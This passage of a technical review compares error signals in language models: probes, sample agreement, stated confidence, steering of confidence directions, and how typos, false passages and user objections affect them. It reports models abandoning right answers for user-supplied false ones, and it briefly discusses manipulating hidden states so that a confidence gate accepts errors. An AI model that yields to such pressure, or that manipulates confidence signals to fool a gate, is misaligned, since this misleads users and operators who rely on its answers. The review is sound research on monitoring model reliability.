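| Some samples differ | Gemma-2-9B | 0.651 | 0.692 | 0.626 | 0.715 |

Among unanimous answers on FinQA, the probe beat the best single output signal by 0.13 to 0.15 on all three models, with intervals that exclude zero. Across both FinQA and TAT-QA, the probe scored 0.68 to 0.77 on unanimous answers, and the best single output signals scored 0.55 to 0.63. The probe's advantage is well established only on FinQA, because TAT-QA had only 44 to 74 unanimous wrong answers per model and two of its three intervals include zero.

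Selecting only unanimous answers puts the output signals at a disadvantage. Agreement is constant within the group, so its AUROC there is 0.5 by definition, and any signal that tends to rise and fall with agreement also loses part of its range. The result therefore shows that probes contain information about errors that agreement misses, which is still useful to an operator who already samples repeatedly. It doesn't show that probes are generally better than output signals by 0.15.

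Over all answers, whether the probe or agreement did better depended on the model. On FinQA, the probe scored higher than agreement for Qwen (0.786 to 0.651) and Gemma (0.776 to 0.724), but agreement scored higher for Llama (0.820 to 0.764). A likely reason is that agreement can't rank unanimous answers against each other, and these made up more than four fifths of Qwen's answers but only about a third of Llama's.

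Chance is also a poor baseline for these probes. Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.625, because hidden states preserve surface features of the text even in an untrained model. Llama's 0.701 on unanimous answers is a modest result against that baseline. The comparison is inexact, though, because Wang ran this control on a pilot set of Qwen answers, both unanimous and non-unanimous.

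Among unanimous answers, the probe that ran before the model answered did nearly as well as the one that read the answer. The difference was about 0.04 for Qwen and Gemma and negligible for Llama. Most of the signal therefore seems to be about the question and the filing, such as how hard the calculation is.

Wang also sorted the wrong answers by type. The probe's advantage was largest when the model had found the right figures but miscalculated, or had got the sign wrong. For these two types, the trained combination of output signals scored between 0.47 and 0.61 and the probe between 0.70 and 0.81. The combination scored higher, between 0.57 and 0.69, when the model had picked the wrong figures from the filing.

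Wang considered a case in which people could review 20% of FinQA answers. Sending them the answers with the lowest probe scores would catch 45% of Qwen's errors, compared with 37% using P(True) and 38% using the trained combination. For Llama, the probe and the combination would both catch 38%. The probe's gains require training data from the same task. A probe trained on one dataset and tested on the other lost 0.07 to 0.16 in AUROC and typically scored below the output signals.

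### A preregistered comparison of three signals

Ghosh and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and pass marks in advance, which limited the risk of comparing many signals and then settling on the analysis that gave the neatest result. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, including a base and an instruction-tuned version of the largest. The six sets of questions were popular and obscure facts from PopQA, hard factual questions from SimpleQA, school mathematics from GSM8K, and easy and hard problems from MATH. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set had 500 questions.

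Ghosh and colleagues first tested whether stated confidence stays the same when the format of the request changes. In one format, the model gave a number from 0 to 100. In another, it chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". In the last, it could answer or pass, with one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one and none for passing. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats.

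| Pair of formats | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and decision to answer | −0.069 |
| Label and decision to answer | 0.247 |

Of 15,000 replies, 13,121 stated a confidence of 90 or more, so the numbers were too bunched to correlate strongly with anything. But the correlation between labels and decisions, which doesn't involve the numbers, was also far below the pass mark. The decisions also contradicted the numbers. Answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, and a model that is right 90% of the time expects 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points from answering. Yet the models chose not to answer 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

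Ghosh and colleagues had also predicted that agreement among ten samples would be the best calibrated signal, followed by a probe and then stated confidence. Instead, the three had nearly the same ECE when each was measured on all the questions where it was available. On the 842 questions that had all three signals, agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence but a worse ECE. The probe's resolution was 0.052, between the other two, and its Brier score of 0.152 was close to agreement's.

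Ghosh and colleagues trained the probe to predict semantic entropy, not correctness. They computed the semantic entropy of ten answers to each question, split the questions at the median, and trained the probe to tell which half a question belonged to. It read the last token of the prompt, before the model answered. Because it was trained on entropy, it misses errors that the model repeats, as other semantic entropy probes do. A probe trained on correctness might have done better or worse on the 842 questions.

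They used these probes to measure how early in the layers the model's later disagreement becomes predictable. In the preregistered test, which used five depths, it became predictable at a deeper layer for mathematics than for facts, but one statistical check was borderline (p = 0.052). In a follow-up with 21 depths, designed after those results, the average onset was 7% of the way through the layers for facts and 28% for mathematics. The onset was the first of two consecutive depths with an AUROC of at least 0.65.

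Early onset doesn't mean that the model had begun to recall the fact. A TF-IDF classifier counts the words and short phrases in a text and gives more weight to those that few texts contain. Given only the question, and with no access to the language model, it beat the probe from the onset layer in 12 of the 24 combinations that passed the validity checks, and tied with it in one more. It won in nine of the 11 combinations that involved factual questions. The wording alone evidently helps a good deal to predict which questions will produce scattered answers, perhaps because some kinds of question are harder than others.

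At their best layers, the probes beat the word counts in all 24 combinations, by 0.04 to 0.25. This consistency partly reflects how the combinations were chosen, because one requirement for including a combination was that the probe beat the word counts at some layer.

Ghosh and colleagues tested two other hypotheses without a clear result. They found no pattern of disagreement between stated and sampled confidence that repeated across models and question sets. They also could not compare the base model's stated confidence with that of its instruction-tuned counterpart, because the base model used essentially only two of the five labels.

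### What words and length predict alone

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) generalizes the comparison with word counts into a rule that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a classifier that reads the prompt and a constant guess of the more common label.

On some benchmarks, surface features separate correct from incorrect answers even more easily. In HaluEval, the correct answers are mostly short names and the fabricated ones are long sentences. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) reports that the number of words alone has an AUROC of 0.970 on 10,000 of its answers. Keeping equal numbers of correct and fabricated answers at each length reduced this to 0.500, but left only 1,108 answers. The AUROC of 0.99 that Cho and colleagues measured for a probe trained on HaluEval could therefore mostly reflect length. On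 another benchmark, HaluBench, a classifier using only word counts from the answer scored 0.842, although the task is to judge whether the answer fits a given text, which the classifier never saw.

Length can also predict errors when models write their own answers. *The Illusion of Progress* tested this with five worked examples in the prompt and a language model as judge. For Llama-3.1-8B, the spread in length among ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.751, close to semantic entropy at 0.773 and perplexity at 0.784. For a Mistral model, the average length of the sampled answers scored 0.713, below semantic entropy at 0.732 but well above perplexity at 0.635.

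Santilli and colleagues found instead that answer length ranked last when language models judged the answers. The two studies used different models and prompts, and *The Illusion of Progress* counted refusals as errors. A refusal is usually a full sentence while a correct answer may be one word, so counting refusals as errors could make length look more useful than it is.

Some established signals also correlate with answer length. The correlation was 0.83 and 0.89 for Eigenscore on the two models, and 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. These signals may still measure more than length, since even a perfect signal of correctness would correlate with length if a model's wrong answers tended to be long. Comparing answers of equal length, as in the corrected version of HaluEval, is a better way to tell whether a signal measures correctness or only length.

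### Holding the question fixed

Difficulty is harder to control for than length because it can't be counted. Kirin tried with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. He gave it logic puzzles that state some facts and rules and ask whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. The probe read only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and he left out solutions that had already stated an answer by then.

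On the first 599 puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, while a baseline using the probabilities of the same 48 tokens had 0.515, so the hidden states seemed to add a great deal. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and added six facts about each puzzle to the baseline, including its length, number of rules and number of proof steps.

| What the classifier receives, second set | AUROC |
|---|---|
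| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and facts about the puzzle | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

The hidden-state probe added 0.153 to a baseline of token probabilities alone. On the same answers, it added about a third as much, 0.053, once the baseline included the facts about the puzzle. The interval for this smaller gain runs from −0.006 to 0.109, so the gain may not be real.

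The probe had a 74% success rate on 73 pairs of solutions (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Difficulty can't explain this result, because both solutions in a pair were to the same puzzle. The hidden states therefore reflect something about the particular attempt and not only about the puzzle.

That information was also available in the text. A TF-IDF classifier that read the same 48 tokens picked the correct solution in 75% of the pairs. Both classifiers may have detected which solution would state its answer earlier. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the incorrect solution did so in 78% of them. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the others.

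The effect has not clearly appeared elsewhere. On school mathematics, the probe picked the correct solution in 53% of 253 pairs, and in 57% of 102 pairs with a related version of the model. Both intervals include 50%. Kirin also found that when several finished samples were available, adding the early probe to their agreement did not measurably improve decisions about abstaining.

The written reasoning of larger models also contains many surface clues to whether the answer is correct. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics. A probe predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 in both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model went back to check something, scored 0.78 and 0.77.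 The difference was statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 they had set in advance as the minimum for crediting the hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the text features still improved the prediction.

Subhnil and colleagues also restarted the model from many points in each wrong solution to see whether it could still reach the right answer. At a threshold of 0.5, the 8B model's probe accepted 47% of the wrong solutions that remained recoverable throughout and 81% of those that became unrecoverable partway through. A differently trained probe on the same hidden states gave the unrecoverable solutions lower scores than the recoverable ones. A good AUROC on final answers therefore doesn't show which errors a probe will miss.

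### Which rankings hold

For open models of up to about 14 billion parameters, stated confidence is usually a weaker signal than agreement among samples. Gabriel and Wang found this in five of their six combinations of model and dataset, and Ghosh and colleagues found the same when they measured resolution. Li and colleagues' question-answering results included some exceptions. The ranking may not extend to commercial models, since the two that Meyer and colleagues tested stated useful confidence levels, with AUROCs above 0.9.

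A probe trained on correct and incorrect answers to similar questions usually predicts correctness better than likelihood or self-verification does. This is the most consistent advantage in the comparisons, but it depends on having labels from the same task. The advantage shrinks when those output signals are also trained on labels. On the full set of TAT-QA answers, Wang's probe and his trained combination of output signals did not differ significantly for any model.

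Neither probes nor agreement has proved consistently better than the other, and the same is true of likelihood and self-verification. Across Wang's six combinations of model and dataset, the probe did better than agreement in three and worse in three. An engineer choosing between two such signals has to test them on the model and questions they will be used with.

Including or excluding refusals can also decide which signal does better. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a hidden-state probe with first-token entropy on a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model. Entropy was better at separating confident errors from unsure ones, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87, compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for the probe. When refusals were included, the probe led by 0.09 to 0.37, and entropy was near or below chance for Llama and Gemma. A model can be very sure of the first word of a refusal,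 so "I don't know" may have the same low first-token entropy as a confident answer.

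## What interventions inside the model show

An accurate probe may detect information that has no effect on the model's output. Changing a hidden state in the middle of a run tests for an effect more directly. The question and the model's weights stay the same, so any difference in the output comes from the change.

### Steering, ablation and their controls

Steering adds a vector to the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer and token. The vector is usually the difference between two averages, one over runs in which the model was confident and one over runs in which it was not:

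$$v=\mu_{\text{high}}-\mu_{\text{low}},\qquad \tilde h=h+\alpha v$$

The strength $\alpha$ determines how far the state moves, and a negative value moves it towards low confidence.

Ablation removes information, for example by replacing a hidden state with its average over many questions. If the behaviour stops, that state was necessary for it. In patching, the researcher damages the input until the behaviour disappears, then restores a single hidden state from an undamaged run. If the behaviour returns, that state contained enough information to produce it. A state can be sufficient but not necessary when another token holds a copy of the same information. Restoring either copy can then bring the behaviour back, but ablating only one has no effect.

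Any large enough change will disturb a model, so these experiments need controls. Adding random vectors of equal size shows how much disturbance to expect from a change unrelated to confidence. Cho and colleagues used this control when they steered along a probe's direction. Reversing the vector is a weaker check. General damage should affect the output in much the same way for both signs, so an opposite effect rules it out, but many other directions might still work equally well. Repeating the change at other tokens and layers shows whether the effect depends on where the change is made.

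### Steering the decision to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, while it responded to SimpleQA questions. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. The researchers warned the model in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

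The vector is the difference between the average hidden states for two groups of 25 questions. The model had answered all of these questions correctly, so the groups did not differ in correctness. They differed in the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, which was large in one group and small in the other. The added vectors were between 1.5% and 6% as long as a typical hidden state.

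Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of 500 other questions. The table shows results for the two strongest settings, averaged over layers 30 to 40. The middle two rows can be derived from the other two.

| | Steered towards low confidence | Steered towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Answered correctly | 20% | 50% |
| Answered wrongly | 14% | 43% |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 59.2% | 53.7% |

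Accuracy among the answered questions fell by only 5.5 percentage points, but wrong answers became three times as common because the model answered many more questions. If steering left the other answers unchanged, about half of the additional answers were correct, so the model had been withholding answers nearly as accurate as the ones it gave. This fits its weak confidence signal, since the probabilities it gave to its chosen options had an AUROC of only 0.62.

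The effect was strongest in the middle layers and reversed when the vector's sign was flipped. The main comparison was with unsteered runs rather than random directions. The design is also somewhat circular because the probability of abstaining helped define the vector. Steering may therefore have acted on the abstain option rather than on a more general signal of confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each possible route. They attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But the model picks the most probable of the five options, so it abstains exactly when abstaining is more probable than the best answer. The 67% comes from a measure of the gap between those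 two probabilities, which was bound to explain much of the effect.

A part of the study without steering gives better support for a general confidence signal. The researchers first measured the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o when it had to choose one of the four answers. They then gave it the same questions with the option to abstain. When the earlier confidence was 0.1 higher, the chance of abstaining was about 12 percentage points lower. The difficulty and content of the question predicted abstention much less well. This result is correlational, but its confidence measure does not depend on the abstain option.

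In all four models tested, the confidence a model stated in words also helped to predict whether it would abstain, even after accounting for token probabilities. Stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, so willingness to answer seems to depend partly on a less accurate signal.

Kumaran and colleagues also changed how often GPT-4o answered by telling it to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given threshold. It abstained more often as they raised the threshold, but it did not follow the rule exactly. When its measured confidence was 80% and the threshold was about 46%, it should have answered, but it abstained half the time.

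### Where stated confidence is formed

A model asked to rate its confidence might work out the rating at that moment, or it might use something it computed earlier, while processing the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these two explanations in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B with TriviaQA questions. Their prompt contained a question, the answer the model had given earlier, a line break, and then the instructions for rating confidence, which ended in a colon.

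This order matters because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state at the line break can contain information about the question and the answer, but not about the later request for a rating. The answer was already in the prompt, so steering after it could change the rating but not the answer.

Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also changed it, but at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at an earlier colon in the instructions. It also had no effect at the token just before the answer, whose final hidden state produces the probabilities for the answer's first token. If the rating merely repeated the answer's likelihood, steering there should have changed the rating.

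The researchers then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a different question, leaving the original question and answer in the prompt. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the model's rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised its rating of a low-confidence one. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had a smaller effect, so the presence of another question's state can't by itself explain the direction of the shift.

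To trace the route, Kumaran and colleagues stopped particular tokens from attending to others in 12 layers at a time. This test used a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9.

| Blocked link | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon to a control token | about 10% |
| Final colon to the question and answer | about 10% |
| Final colon to the line break | about 21% |
| Line break to the answer | about 20% |

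The link from the line break to the answer mattered at layers 22 to 28, and the link from the colon to the line break mattered at layers 30 to 36. This order suggests that the model first gathers information from the answer at the line break, then passes it to the colon, where it states the rating. But roughly four in five ratings stayed the same when either link was blocked, so this route can't be the only one. With the longer original prompt, blocking the link from the colon to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information travelled through the more than 100 tokens in between.

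The hidden state at the line break also contained information that likelihood scores lacked. Six likelihood measures together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state explained 38%. This extra information did not make stated confidence more accurate than likelihood. On the same kind of questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 and average token likelihood had 0.75.

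The patching and swap results pointed to the same position in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Ablating the line break alone had little effect in this model, because tokens in the written reasoning contained similar information.

### The same position in self-verification

The hidden state at the line break also affects whether a model accepts its own answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, 75.5% of them correctly. When shown each answer again and asked whether it was correct, the model accepted 98% of the correct answers but also 68% of the wrong ones.

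A probe at the line break predicted these verdicts with an AUROC of 0.986, although the request to verify came later in the prompt. Among wrong answers, the probe scored 0.958, while average token likelihood was at chance with 0.481. These scores measure prediction of the model's verdict, not of whether the answer was true. The model accepted 68% of its wrong answers, so a probe that predicted every verdict correctly would still miss those errors.

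Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the position influences the verdict on 1,000 questions by replacing the answer's tokens with averages and restoring one hidden state at a time. They measured sensitivity with *d′*, which is zero when a model accepts right and wrong answers equally often and grows as the gap between the two rates widens.

| Hidden state restored | Best *d′* | Layer |
|---|---|---|
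| None, answer replaced | 0.09 | |
| Last token of the answer | 1.23 | 15 |
| Line break after the answer | 0.89 | 30 |
| Last token of the prompt | 1.25 | 35 |
| No damage to the answer | 1.17 | |

Restoring the line break alone recovered 74% of the lost sensitivity. Restoring the next token recovered none at any layer, even though a probe could predict the verdict about equally well from either token. The next token evidently contained a readable copy of the information, but the model did not use that copy for its verdict.

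Ablating the line break alone changed *d′* by no more than 0.06. Ablating the last answer token at layer 27 left a *d′* of 0.82, while ablating both tokens left 0.31. The two tokens therefore contain overlapping information, and the line break matters most when the last answer token is missing. To stop a model from using its confidence, an operator would have to find every copy of this information.

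The line break also contained a little information about whether the model could correct itself. In 856 cases the model replaced a wrong answer with a new one, and about a third of the new answers were right. The probe predicted which replacements would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, compared with 0.524 for stated confidence. The probe's result is better than chance but too weak for a dependable gate.

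### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

A model's stated confidence could be poor even if its hidden states contain a good estimate of its accuracy, because the model does not use that estimate when it writes a number. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this gap in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. One probe predicted how often a model would get a question right in 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence it would state.

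In the base version of Qwen, both probes worked, but the cosine between their weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Two unrelated directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine that small. The small cosine alone doesn't prove that the signals are independent, because the values of two coordinates of a hidden state can be perfectly correlated even though their axes are perpendicular.

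Miao and Ungar compared ten directions for accuracy with ten for stated confidence. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, close to the 79 degrees between random sets. When they removed all the accuracy directions, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance. When they removed the confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%, depending on the layer. The strongest correlation they found between the two sets of values was 0.40. The two signals are therefore mostly separate in this model, with some overlap.

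The cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions also depends on how researchers define the directions and what the prompt asks the model to do. When the researchers used differences between averages instead of probe weights, the cosine reached +0.26 for a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating. It fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt also told the model to solve the problem, which means the direction for high stated confidence pointed partly away from the one for accuracy.

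Miao and Ungar call this reversal "reasoning contamination". But their combined prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal is therefore more likely to come from the instruction to solve the problem than from the reasoning itself.

They also steered the models along the direction for stated confidence. They built this direction by asking each question with 11 different notes, most urging caution or confidence, and comparing the hidden states that went with high and low confidence ratings for the same question. The table shows the base models' mean stated confidence on TriviaQA, in percent.

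| Model | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.5 | 56.2 | 94.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 | 48.1 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.5 | 60.6 | 67.8 |

The effect was large for Mistral and Llama and smaller for Qwen. Vectors built from mathematics problems also worked on trivia and general knowledge, though only weakly for Qwen. Vectors from the base models worked on their instruction-tuned versions as well. In the tuned Llama model, stated confidence ranged from 11% to 96%, which suggests that post-training left the direction at least partly intact.

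These interventions were much stronger than the ones that changed Gemma's abstentions. At the settings in the table, the added vector was three quarters as long as a typical hidden state, and the experiment included no random vectors of that length for comparison. The results changed steadily with the strength of the intervention, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, but other directions might also work.

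In these tests, the model rated its confidence without solving the problem. The researchers measured its accuracy in separate, unsteered runs, so the steering could not affect it. When they steered a model that had to give both a rating and a solution, stronger steering of confidence also reduced accuracy. Steering confidence can therefore impair problem-solving if it continues while the model works on the answer.

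### Moving the score while the answer stays fixed

Changing the model only after it has finished its answer avoids this side effect. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*. For each mathematics problem, Qwen3-4B wrote its reasoning, then its answer, then "yes" or "no" for whether it was confident. It wrote "yes" for 97.5% of the problems.

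A probe at the last token before this verdict estimated how likely a "yes" was to accompany a wrong answer. If the estimate was at least 0.5, the method rescaled the outputs of attention heads in the next four layers, using factors learned from labelled examples. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up an attention block. The intervention changed 82.2% of the unjustified "yes" verdicts to "no", along with 10.8% of the justified ones. The AUROC of the probability of "yes" rose from 0.665 to 0.903. On a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method changed 52.5% of the unjustified verdicts and 11.6% of the justified ones.

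Li and colleagues also steered Qwen along the average difference between wrong answers that got a "yes" verdict and wrong answers that got a "no". This changed only 0.1% of the unjustified verdicts. When one steering vector fails, that is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use its hidden states for confidence, because a different intervention in nearby layers can still work.

The better AUROC came from the probe, which had learned from labelled answers which verdicts were likely to be wrong, rather than from new evidence about the problems or further reasoning by the model. Miao and Ungar used a probe in a similar way. For each mathematics problem, they chose a steering strength that would make the model's stated confidence roughly match the probe's estimate of accuracy. The ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama and from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral. They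 did not report the ECE of the probe's own estimates, so it is unclear whether an operator who could read the probe directly would gain anything from the steering.

The same steering would make the model state a wrong target just as readily. In all these experiments, the hidden states that influence a rating or a decision to answer can be set to values that the question and answer would not have produced. Because these states have an effect and are not just by-products, changing them changes the confidence, whether or not the answer is any more likely to be right. The interventions required white-box access and the ability to change a running model. An attacker who controls only the input has to find an image or text that changes the hidden states in a similar way.

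## Changed wording, misleading context and adversarial prompts

Anyone who supplies text to a model can affect its confidence, often unintentionally, through typos in a question, errors in a retrieved document or objections to a correct answer.

Such changes can defeat a confidence gate by changing either the model's answer or its confidence score without a matching change in the other. Suppose the gate accepts answers that score above 0.7, and a model answers a question correctly with a score of 0.9. If a changed input leads the model to a wrong answer and the score stays at 0.9, the gate accepts an error. If the model keeps its correct answer but the score falls to 0.5, the gate withholds a good answer. If the model keeps a wrong answer but its score rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the gate accepts it.

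Both failures can lower AUROC on the changed inputs, so AUROC alone doesn't distinguish them. Telling them apart requires comparing the answer and the score for the same question before and after the change, which only some studies report.

### Typos and unfamiliar wording

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, from researchers at Meta and the University of Zurich, tests whether models can still tell true statements from false ones when the wording is unusual. The researchers added increasing amounts of typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda, negated them, and translated them into French and Spanish. They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each altered set was to the model. For a family of models with public training data, perplexity closely tracked how often the statements' word sequences occurred in that data.

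They tested ten open models with a linear probe, a small neural network similar to SAPLMA, and P(True). Because they trained new probes on each altered version of the statements, a low AUROC means that true and false statements had become harder to separate in the hidden states, not that the probe was applied to unfamiliar text.

On simple factual statements in their original wording, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B. All three got worse as perplexity rose, and P(True) declined fastest. On exam questions that the model answered correctly in their usual wording, the separation also declined at least as steeply as on the full set.

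The rate of decline varied widely between models. For the neural-network probe, the slope of AUROC against perplexity was −0.07 for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and −1.53 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The study calls these slopes standardized, but a fully standardized slope with a single predictor can't be below −1. The scale is therefore unclear, and the slopes are more useful for ranking the models than for judging how far AUROC fell.

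Unfamiliarity doesn't explain everything either. Translation hardly raised perplexity but lowered AUROC more than the other changes would suggest. Negation affected neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the neural-network probe. So when probes like SAPLMA fail on negated statements, the cause is probably their training data, since the hidden states still contain the distinction between true and false statements.

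The study shows that the information a probe needs can disappear, although some loss is unavoidable because enough typos would make any sentence unreadable. It uses ready-made statements rather than a model's own answers, so it does not show whether the model would also have given a different answer.

Bakman and colleagues tested smaller changes under more realistic conditions. They altered one or two characters in each question and let the model write its own answer. They ran the tests on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, using trivia and school mathematics questions. They scored the 19 methods by the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much precision improves as a gate rejects the least confident answers. PRR is 0 when the answers are ranked randomly and 1 when they are ranked perfectly. Most methods did about as well with typos as without them.

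The two results are compatible. Changing one or two characters alters the question only slightly, and a model given a misspelled question still answers in normal spelling. Likelihood scores, and probes applied at the end of the answer, are therefore based largely on ordinary text.

Earlier conversation did little harm either. Bakman and colleagues placed three questions and answers, sometimes from a different subject, before each new question. Only a score based on the model's attention patterns performed clearly worse. With GPT-4o-mini, earlier mathematics questions improved the likelihood-based scores on new ones. Individual scores may still shift, as they did with Mahaut and colleagues' paraphrases and Ghosh and colleagues' formats for stating confidence.

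### False passages

Many systems retrieve documents and place them before the question. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) studied how a false passage affects token-level uncertainty. They had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible errors. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times each with no passage, the true passage and the false one.

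With the false passage, the share of correct answers was near zero for most questions. Zhou and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly more than 60% of the time without a passage but less than 40% of the time with the false one. The model could usually answer these questions, so a good uncertainty score should have risen when the passage contradicted what the model had learned. Instead, the score tended to fall in all three models, although the average drop was modest in one. True passages also lowered the score, so it evidently fell when a passage supplied an answer, whether or not the passage was true.

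In these cases the answer changed and the confidence signal gave no warning. The size of the effect is hard to judge, because the results appear only as plotted distributions and the uncertainty score is an unusual one. It uses the $K$ largest logits $a_k$ at each token:

$$\mathrm{EU}=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k+1)}$$

For logits of 20 and 18, the score is 2/40, or 0.05. Adding 10 to both logits lowers the score to 0.033, but the tokens' softmax probabilities stay at 0.88 and 0.12. A passage could therefore lower the score without increasing the model's confidence as measured by token probabilities. The comparison also used only the most certain tokens in each answer.

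One example suggests that the probabilities can change too. When asked for the president of the United States, Qwen2.5-7B gave its top token a logit of 30.6 and the next one 25.9. After a false claim that an invented person had won the 2024 election, the top logit was 45.3 and the next was 32.0. The larger gap means that the model gave the first token of the false name a higher probability than it had given its original top token.

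Zhou and colleagues conclude that hidden-state probes detect unreliable answers better than token uncertainty does. On trivia with Qwen2.5-7B, a probe at the last answer token had an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.774 for average log-probability and 0.736 for P(True). But these comparisons cover trivia, misconceptions and mathematics, with no separate result for answers given after a false passage, so they don't show that a probe would catch the errors such passages cause. A probe might miss them, since Kadavath and colleagues found that even misleading hints raised P(IK).

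### Objections and repeated questions

A user can also change a model's answer by disputing it. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated what the user says about the model's answer from any alternative answer the user supplies. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly, and then received one of several follow-up messages.

| Follow-up message | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong | Accuracy afterwards |
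|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
| Agrees with the answer | 2 | 8 | 56.5% |
| Objects, offers no alternative | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| Objects and gives a false answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |
| States a false answer without objecting | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |

The model usually adopted whatever answer the user supplied. When the user objected without offering an alternative, the model abandoned more than half of its right answers but corrected few of its wrong ones. Tran found the same pattern with 27 other wordings of the messages.

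He then measured four signals on the same conversations: stated confidence, the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, P(True), and a linear probe that he had trained on the model's initial answers and did not retrain. The table shows the average change after the follow-up message.

| Follow-up message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
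| Agrees with the answer | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and gives a false answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Asking again changed whether the answer was correct in only five cases, but it shifted three of the four confidence signals, and not all in the same direction. Confidence changed most clearly without a change in the answer for 67 wrong answers that the model repeated word for word. The probe's score for them rose by an average of 0.40.

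Tran got that figure from questions he had also used to train the probe. When he later trained new probes without the test questions, the average rise for all wrong answers that stayed wrong was 0.32 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.39). He attributes the higher likelihood to how fluently the model repeats itself, which is plausible because the earlier answer is now in the conversation, where the model can copy it.

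The signals failed in different ways when the user objected and gave a false answer. This comparison covers 195 questions for which the model stated a readable confidence both times.

| Signal | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 | 0.497 | 0.375 |
| Likelihood | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.230 | 0.411 |
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 | 0.118 | 0.260 |
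| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.220 | 0.203 |

Average likelihood hardly changed, even though 30 right answers became wrong. The probe's score partly tracked correctness, falling by 0.35 on average when a right answer became wrong. But it also rose by 0.27 on answers that stayed wrong, which explains part of the probe's drop in AUROC.

P(True) kept its AUROC because it fell by an average of 0.845 on the answers that had become wrong. Since P(True) lies between 0 and 1, its average on those answers must have dropped from at least 0.845 to at most 0.155. The model had therefore adopted answers that, on average, it rated as very likely false when asked to check them.

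Stated confidence got better at ranking answers and its ECE fell, but it was still a poor estimate of accuracy. Average stated confidence dropped from 0.28 to 0.10 while accuracy fell from 59% to 44%, so it was about 0.3 too low both times.

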